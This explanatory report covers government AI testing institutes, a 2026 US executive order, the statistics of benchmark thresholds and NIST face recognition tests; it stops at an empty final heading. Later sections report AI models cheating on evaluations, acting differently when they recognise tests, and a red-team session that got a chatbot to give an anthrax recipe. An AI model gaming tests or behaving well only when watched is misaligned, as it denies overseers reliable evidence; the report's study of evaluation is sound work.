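# Government-run AI measurement institutes and their role in regulation and competition

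## What government AI testing institutes are and why rules depend on measurement

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that measure what AI models can do and how well their built-in safeguards work. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and at least ten governments now have one. Their official names refer variously to safety, security or standards, but "measurement institute" fits them all. Hardly any can make rules or fine companies, and most get access to a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

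Regulators need such bodies, or someone doing the same work, whenever a rule applies only to models above a certain level of danger. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets such a rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, based on their ability to attack computer systems. Under section 3, several federal agencies develop classified tests of that ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models exceed it. Developers of these "covered frontier models" can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing.

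A rule that sets a threshold for an AI model's capabilities has no content until someone tests for them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to older American export controls, which set their limits in bit lengths for encryption or in the performance of computing hardware. A company can get those numbers directly from its own product, but a model's ability to find and exploit a software flaw comes out of training, and even the developer learns of it only by testing. Without tests, the threshold applies either to no model or to whichever model an official happens to be worried about.

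### The argument for public measurement

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued for public testing in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), two years before the first institute existed. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institutes now test, so the case came partly from within the industry.

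Developers know more about their AI models than governments do, because they have each model first and can test it on anything. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too ad hoc and too slow. They compared AI with the economy, which governments manage using regular inflation figures. No government had similar regular measurements for AI.

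Developers also have a financial incentive to report reassuring results, because they earn money by releasing a model and lose some when a finding delays it. This can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies. In tests for dangerous abilities, a tester who tries less hard gets a more reassuring answer. Specialists call the effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget, elicitation. A company that reports on itself chooses how much of this effort to make and which results to publish.

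A government without its own tests has little basis for judging a company's claims about its AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that companies would exploit this lack of information by deploying systems that harm others. They expected releases to surprise policymakers, who would then pass hurried, imprecise laws. They also expected industry to fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

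Whittlestone and Clark favored public testers over private ones because government staff would choose questions that fit the decisions ahead, could advise other departments, and would make the state less dependent on outsiders. The last reason has become stronger. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit what those firms see and can choose to go without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

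However, having an institute is not enough. In the summer of 2026 the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, which looks much like the hurried intervention Whittlestone and Clark predicted. The country had had a testing centre for more than two years by then, and the centre had apparently tested the model only days earlier. But its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Whittlestone and Clark had also foreseen that a measurement body might never fully connect to the parts of government that make decisions.

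The institutes also go further than the 2021 proposal did. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and in a footnote they rejected privileged access to companies' internal property. Much of their programme was monitoring, or repeated measurement over time, such as counts of research papers, rankings of products by fairness, and figures on who holds the computing power. The case for testing a model before its public release also depends on the premise that some harms occur at release or even earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that, without a view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper also concedes that benchmarks often miss the abilities that matter, which limits any rule that relies on them.

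### Capture and pretext

Whoever controls a measurement can distort it. Whittlestone and Clark worried mainly that companies could capture the standards if governments stayed passive, and then "mark their own work". An institute that can examine models only with companies' permission faces a milder version of this risk, because it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Whittlestone and Clark wrote much less about governments distorting measurements, which has been the more prominent complaint since the June order.

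Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the government's part in choosing who gets early access, warning of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Secrecy makes such abuse harder to rule out. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, observes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's own auditors no role. Smaller AI companies cannot find out where the threshold lies or how consistently the NSA applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outsider with the relevant expertise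 can catch a mistake. In August the White House declared the framework finished but would not disclose its contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The usual reply is to keep the measurement and make the procedure around it more transparent. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and asks for published thresholds, fixed time limits, outcomes that outsiders can understand and someone accountable for them. The export controls suggest that this can work, since officials published the thresholds but kept their assessment methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, as outside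 assessors. The agencies would keep the final decision.

Hickok grants that keeping a benchmark classified stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Even so, the objection that testing can serve as a pretext seems strong when the test is secret and the official who controls it also makes the decision. It seems much weaker against measurement in general, because a government can hurt a company without a benchmark. Before the June order existed, the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. A company could at least contest a published result.

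### Institutes, regulators, standards bodies and auditors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a measurement institute. It tests models, reports its findings to the developer and the rest of government, and publishes much of its research, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

The European Union's AI Office is both a measurement institute and a regulator. It can evaluate general-purpose models, demand documents from their providers, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The combination is familiar in other industries. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards.

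Standards bodies write down agreed methods. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard on how organisations should manage AI. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, contributes through its AI consortium, which prepares "zero drafts" of testing standards and submits them to the standardisation process led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

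A private auditor examines a particular company with that company's consent. The closest equivalent in AI is an evaluator such as METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. METR has no government licence. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create licensed auditors supervised by the American testing centre. Transformer reported in July 2026 that frontier companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

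### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation, meaning a structured test of a model's capabilities or its protections, begins with the choice of a risk. The American centre concentrates on risks it considers demonstrable, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The testers then need access to the model. They need no permission to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but they depend on a voluntary agreement to test any other model before release. CAISI, as the American centre called itself in May 2026, announced that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, and therefore what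 a criminal could get from it by bypassing them.

To test a model's capabilities, staff set tasks such as finding a software flaw, give the model tools and time, and score its attempts. Scoring is harder when models act as agents, carrying out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who reads through all the steps will notice.

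Institutes test safeguards separately, with the protections switched on and the testers acting as attackers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in London in which four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

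The institute then tells the company about the weakness, the company tries to fix it and reports back, and the testers can try again. How much the public learns varies widely. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessment reports.

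### From Bletchley to the present

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued much as Whittlestone and Clark had that companies could not be left to evaluate their own systems. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, at the same time. Japan followed in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had institutes by the end of that year. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia did so in November.

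By then governments were moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

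Both founding institutes changed again in 2026. The British government dissolved the science department in July and placed AISI under the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In October the American centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. By early November the centre had no permanent director, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The institutes' work changed less than their names. Two people told Transformer that, as of July 2026, the American centre was testing frontier models much as it had under President Biden.

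The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Institute | Parent body | Power over developers | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | None; voluntary access | £60m planned for 2026/27; a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | None; voluntary access | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years |
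| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Not known |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Not known; about 23 staff |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None | S$10m a year |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own | 10 to 20 billion won a year (tentative) |
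| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50m over five years |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | A$29.9m over four years |

Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets differ. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the budget of its American counterpart, while the Associated Press put the ratio at about eight in November. Most of the difference comes from how they counted the American budget. The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press counted only this amount. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund,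 which the centre can spend over two years, for a total of about $15 million. The think tank IFP uses the same total.

Neither news organisation printed the British figure, but the official plans fit both ratios. DSIT, the science department that housed the institute until July 2026, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Mint's *AI oversight* compares £66 million with $10 million, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million for Britain but a single-year figure of about $10 million for the United States, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

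Eight to one is probably the fairer measure of lasting capacity, because a loan runs out, but that ratio may soon change. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the extra £120 million but does not specify the period it covers. Spread evenly over four years, it would raise the British budget to about £90 million a year and the ratio to twelve to one. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the American centre $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and IFP estimates at least $84 million, which is roughly what Britain already spends.

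## How reliable a test must be before a rule can rest on it

The executive order of June 2026 requires a yes-or-no decision on whether each model exceeds the threshold. A test gives only an estimate, which would have been somewhat different with other tasks or on another day. In early 2026 NIST published two documents on how to produce such estimates and how far to trust them.

### What NIST recommends

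NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The American centre released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It was apparently still a draft in early September, when a list of NIST publications included AI 800-3 but no final version of AI 800-2.

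*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's draft advice to evaluators. They should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and state whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or by proxy. The procedure should allow fair comparison between models and resemble real use. Evaluators should consider carefully before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers. They should report a margin of error with every score and make no claims beyond what the test covered.

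*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in final form as AI 800-3 on 17 February 2026, distinguishes two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The two can differ, just as a learner driver who has practised only the examiner's route may drive well on that route and badly everywhere else.

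If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. For this reason, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out.

A rule could use either measure. "Solves at least half of these 100 tasks" is easy to check, but it covers only those 100 tasks, and a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. A government worried about hacking cares mostly about software that is not in the test, so it needs generalized accuracy and has to accept that measure's wider margin of error.

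### A threshold of 50%

Suppose a rule applies to any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain class of tasks, and a model solves 55 of the 100 tasks in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. When each task is either solved or not, the standard error of the score is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

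where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about five percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it runs from about 45% to 65%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate.

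Suppose a rule covers models with a true success rate above 50%, and a model solves 55 of 100 test tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the model's true rate could plausibly be well above the threshold or below it. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 55 or more of the tasks about 18% of the time. An official could not show at the usual 95% standard that the rule covers this model, nor could the developer show that it doesn't.

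With 550 of 1,000 tasks solved, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 52% to 58%, so the official can now apply the rule. Ten times as many tasks made the interval only about three times narrower, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how close the score is to the line. About 380 are enough for a score of 55%, but a score of 51% requires about 9,600.

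These figures hold only if the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. A benchmark may contain ten questions about the same passage of text, or ten tasks built around the same piece of software. A model will tend to solve all ten tasks or fail all ten, depending on whether it can work with the software, so the group gives less information than ten unrelated tasks would. In the extreme case, where the results within each group are always identical, 1,000 tasks in groups of ten give only as much information as 100 independent tasks.

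Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how strongly results within each group are correlated. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the simple one. The table applies these two ratios to the example.

| Result | Standard error | 95% interval | Is the model shown to be over 50%? |
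|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 unrelated tasks | 5.0 points | 45% to 65% | No |
| 550 of 1,000 unrelated tasks | 1.6 points | 52% to 58% | Yes |
| 550 of 1,000 tasks, related as in MGSM | 3.0 points | 49% to 61% | No |
| 550 of 1,000 tasks, related as in DROP | 4.8 points | 46% to 64% | No |

Running the same tasks again can reduce only part of a test's error. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and repeated runs average out this inconsistency. The rest of the error comes from the choice of tasks, and repeated runs do not reduce it. In an example of Miller's, the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second run then removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and unlimited runs would remove two thirds.

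Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. When they tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate a model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but their results on a given question varied much less between attempts in one set than in the other.

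In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to give that difference more weight. They describe two AI agents with the same accuracy. One always fails on the same tasks, so its users can plan around them, and the other fails unpredictably. The researchers recommend running every task several times as a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

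### Errors that more tasks do not cure

A margin of error accounts only for random variation, such as which questions happen to be on the test. If something shifts every score ten points in the same direction, a larger test will narrow the margin of error but leave the scores ten points off.

The most basic of these errors is poor validity, where a test measures something other than what its users say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world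 tasks. More than a quarter took at least some tasks from whatever data was at hand, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles large numbers.

A single expert coded most of the articles in the review, and on the 46 that two experts coded, they agreed only moderately. The review covers academic papers up to 2024 but not the tests that institutes build for themselves, so it is better evidence about existing benchmarks that a regulator could adopt.

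Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by comparing benchmark results, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but safety benchmarks supposedly on the same subject often produced rankings that agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test in the reports that accompany new commercial models, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A rule that set a minimum BBQ score might therefore mainly exclude models that reason badly. Desai and colleagues grant that weak agreement may only mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things. Even then, whether a model passed would depend on which benchmark the rule's drafters chose.

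Developers train models on vast amounts of text, and if that text includes a test's questions, a model can answer from memory and score higher. Bean and colleagues think such leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite evidence that models score significantly lower on new problems of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. A leaked test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more capable than it is, while a leaked test of refusals makes it look safer.

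The usual remedy is held-out test data, which the tester keeps secret, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on secret datasets in fields such as genomics and public safety (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). In October the company Scale AI released results from DualChem, a held-out test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the American centre. Models were generally about 50% accurate, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. With 600 unrelated questions, the 95% interval around such a score is about four points either way. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes or poor validity.

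Weak elicitation usually lowers scores, because the tester gets less out of the model than a determined user would. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which advises third-party testers, lists settings that change the result, including the prompt's wording, the amount of reasoning the model does, and the number of attempts. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. It would be under a 50% threshold with one attempt but far over it with five, so a rule has to specify the number of attempts or refer to a testing protocol that does.

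Good elicitation also uses up tasks. Testers who adjust prompts until a model does well on certain tasks will overstate its ability if they then report its score on those same tasks. As a rule of thumb, the network therefore suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks, or a smaller share for very large benchmarks, and keeping the rest for the final score. In the example above, that would leave 200 to 300 of the 1,000 tasks. Even with 300, a score of 55% has an interval of about 49% to 61%, so the official again cannot apply the rule.

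### Models that cheat or notice the test

Most capability tests assume that a model which reaches the goal has shown the ability being tested. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that all five frontier models it had examined for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The tests asked models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Without being prompted to cheat, models sometimes looked for the answer online or interfered with systems that were not part of the exercise.

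The institute used an automated monitor to look for attempts to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the margin of error is about two and a half to three percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is then probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The monitor may also have missed some attempts, so the true rates are probably higher.

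A model's attempt to cheat on a test may fail. The UK institute reads test transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to its knowledge no published score includes a successful cheat. Without that check, cheating could inflate scores by a large amount. If a model cheated in ten of 100 runs, and every attempt worked and escaped notice, a score of 55 would include only 45 solutions reached without cheating.

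Asking a model about its cheating is no substitute for reading the transcripts. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Reading transcripts is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. NIST (2025) recommends using AI tools to help with the reading, setting clearer rules, and designing tasks with fewer loopholes. Cheating can still ruin a test, and the UK institute notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

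A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. This comparison doesn't establish that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, considered refusing, and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

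Other experiments also disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they do otherwise. But it also cites Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, so such a change is at least possible. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to know that it was in a test. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a regulator should not be reassured when a model says nothing about being tested.

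### Restricting a safe model or clearing a dangerous one

A regulator with an imperfect test can make two mistakes. It can restrict a safe model, so that the developer loses sales and the public loses a useful product, or it can clear a dangerous one. Industrial testers have long faced the same problem. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Making the limit for acceptance stricter than the limit in the rule lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, and making it looser does the opposite.

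In the example, a regulator that restricts a model only when the whole 95% interval is above 50% would restrict models that solve at least 60 of the 100 tasks. This protects developers, but a fair number of dangerous models would get through. If the regulator instead clears a model only when the whole interval is below 50%, the model can solve at most 40 tasks. This protects the public, but some safe models would not be cleared. Scores from 41 to 59 are inconclusive, so the rule has to specify whether models in that range are restricted or cleared. With 1,000 unrelated tasks, the inconclusive range narrows to between 470 and 530.

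The costs of the two mistakes can settle where the limit should be. Let q be the probability that a model is over the threshold. Restricting it is the better choice on average when

q × (cost of clearing a dangerous model) > (1 − q) × (cost of restricting a safe one)

If clearing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the regulator should restrict a model whenever q, the probability that its true success rate is above the line, exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Suppose the line is 50% and the regulator has no earlier evidence about the model. If the model solves 45 of 100 tasks, q is roughly 16%, so the regulator should restrict it even though it scored below the line. If it instead solves 450 of 1,000 unrelated tasks, q falls below 0.1%, and the regulator can safely clear it. A developer with a safe model therefore benefits from a larger test, especially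 where the regulator is cautious. If restricting a safe model would do ten times as much harm as clearing a dangerous one, the regulator should restrict only when q exceeds about 91%. It should then clear even a model that solved 55 of 100 tasks, for which q is about 84%.

Nobody knows how the harm of missing a dangerous model compares with the harm of flagging a safe one, and people will disagree about it. For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, missing a dangerous model seems very likely to be the worse mistake. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on how to study the harm that people could do with a model's help, takes this view and recommends tests large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Testers would need about 1,300 unrelated tasks to have a 95% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 55% is over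 a 50% line. With 380 tasks, the chance is only about even.

Tests of safeguards need even larger samples, because the failures that matter are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. That model has a 73% chance of getting through a 313-prompt test without a failure. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which for 520 prompts is 0.57% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

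Testing every model this thoroughly would be expensive. The international standard *Statistical methods* describes a cheaper two-stage procedure, in which a second test reduces the risk of a wrong decision. An institute could give every model a short test and give the long one only to those that score near the threshold. It would still have to deal with cheating and weak elicitation separately, because the margin of error does not account for them.

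## NIST's face recognition tests, open to any vendor

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2002, when it took over the work from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Vendors enter voluntarily, and NIST runs their software on photographs the vendors have never seen and publishes the results. The programme therefore offers two decades of evidence on how held-out testing works in practice and how public rankings affect a market.

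In 2023 NIST split its programme, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as estimating a person's age. NIST used to run the tests every two to four years. In 2017 it began letting developers submit software at any time because companies wanted more frequent evaluations, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

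### How a vendor enters

Companies, research institutes and universities anywhere in the world can enter free of charge. The main work for entrants is the engineering needed to fit their software to NIST's standard interface. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and applications from generic email addresses.

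The vendor sends NIST an encrypted, compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST first checks that the program gives the same results on its machines as on the vendor's, then runs the full test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules. The program may not contact any server or learn from the test images. If NIST catches it trying to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST also provides no training images, because buyers normally use such software as supplied.

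The photographs come from government files, including visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots, which makes the test realistic. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* describes criticism of the programme for using, without consent, images of exploited children, visa applicants and people who had been arrested.

NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, with error rates for different kinds of photograph and figures for speed and memory use. Once NIST receives a vendor's software, the vendor can no longer withdraw without leaving a public record, so it can't see its score before deciding whether to publish it, as an AI company can with its own tests.

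### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software does two main jobs. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. One-to-many matching searches a database for the person in a photograph. In both, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator usually sets a threshold above which a score counts as a match.

A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold, the score required for a match, reduces false positives but increases false negatives, because some pairs of photographs of the same person have low scores.

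Suppose a driving licence office receives 10,000 applications a day, 100 of them from people who already have a licence under another name. The office searches its database for each applicant's face. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested a Microsoft algorithm on this kind of search with a database of 12 million people. With no threshold, the algorithm always returned the most similar face, and in searches for people in the database, that face belonged to someone else 0.45% of the time. With a similarity threshold that limited false positives to one per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, the algorithm missed 15.8% of the people who were in it. The table applies these rates to the licence office.

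| Setting | Applicants staff must check | New applicants wrongly flagged | Repeat applicants missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 10,000 | 9,900 | Fewer than 1 |
| One false positive per 1,000 searches | About 94 | About 10 | About 16 |

The office would probably have to choose the strict threshold, because it doesn't have the staff to check everyone. A detective with a single photograph of a suspect could manage without one. The balance between correct and false matches also depends on how common fraud is. If only ten of the 10,000 applicants already had a licence, the strict threshold would flag about eight of them along with ten innocent people, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent.

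### What the tests found

*Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that the only face recognition algorithm tested in 1993 failed to match 79 of every 100 pairs of photographs of the same person, at a threshold allowing one false positive per 1,000. By 2002 the average failure rate had fallen to 20 in 100.

The largest improvement on record came between the 2014 and 2018 reports. NIST (2018) announced that the share of failed searches had fallen from 4% to 0.2%, after falling only from 5% to 4% between 2010 and 2014. Grother and colleagues repeated the earlier test exactly, with the same database of 1.6 million people, and found that the best algorithm's miss rate had fallen from 4.1% to 0.23%, a factor of about 18. With a strict threshold, such as a licence office would use, it fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a factor of only six.

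Grother and colleagues attributed the improvement to convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method for images that vendors adopted in those years. By then, at least 28 developers had software better than the best from 2013. But error rates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to over 50%, and Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed".

Accuracy has continued to improve. In 2018, the best algorithm missed 10.7% of matches when searching a database of 12 million people, with one false positive allowed per 1,000 searches. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that the France-based vendor Idemia missed 1.11% in 2026 under the same false-positive limit.

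The programme's other major result is that error rates differ between groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

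These differences matter because operators nearly always use one threshold for everyone. A threshold that gives one false match per 100,000 comparisons in one group may give one per 1,000 in another. Many academic studies had hidden the problem by adjusting the threshold until every group had the same false positive rate.

The study did not investigate causes, but several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training may matter. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the problem was not inherent in the technology. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the problem still existed as of September 2026.

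### Effects on competition

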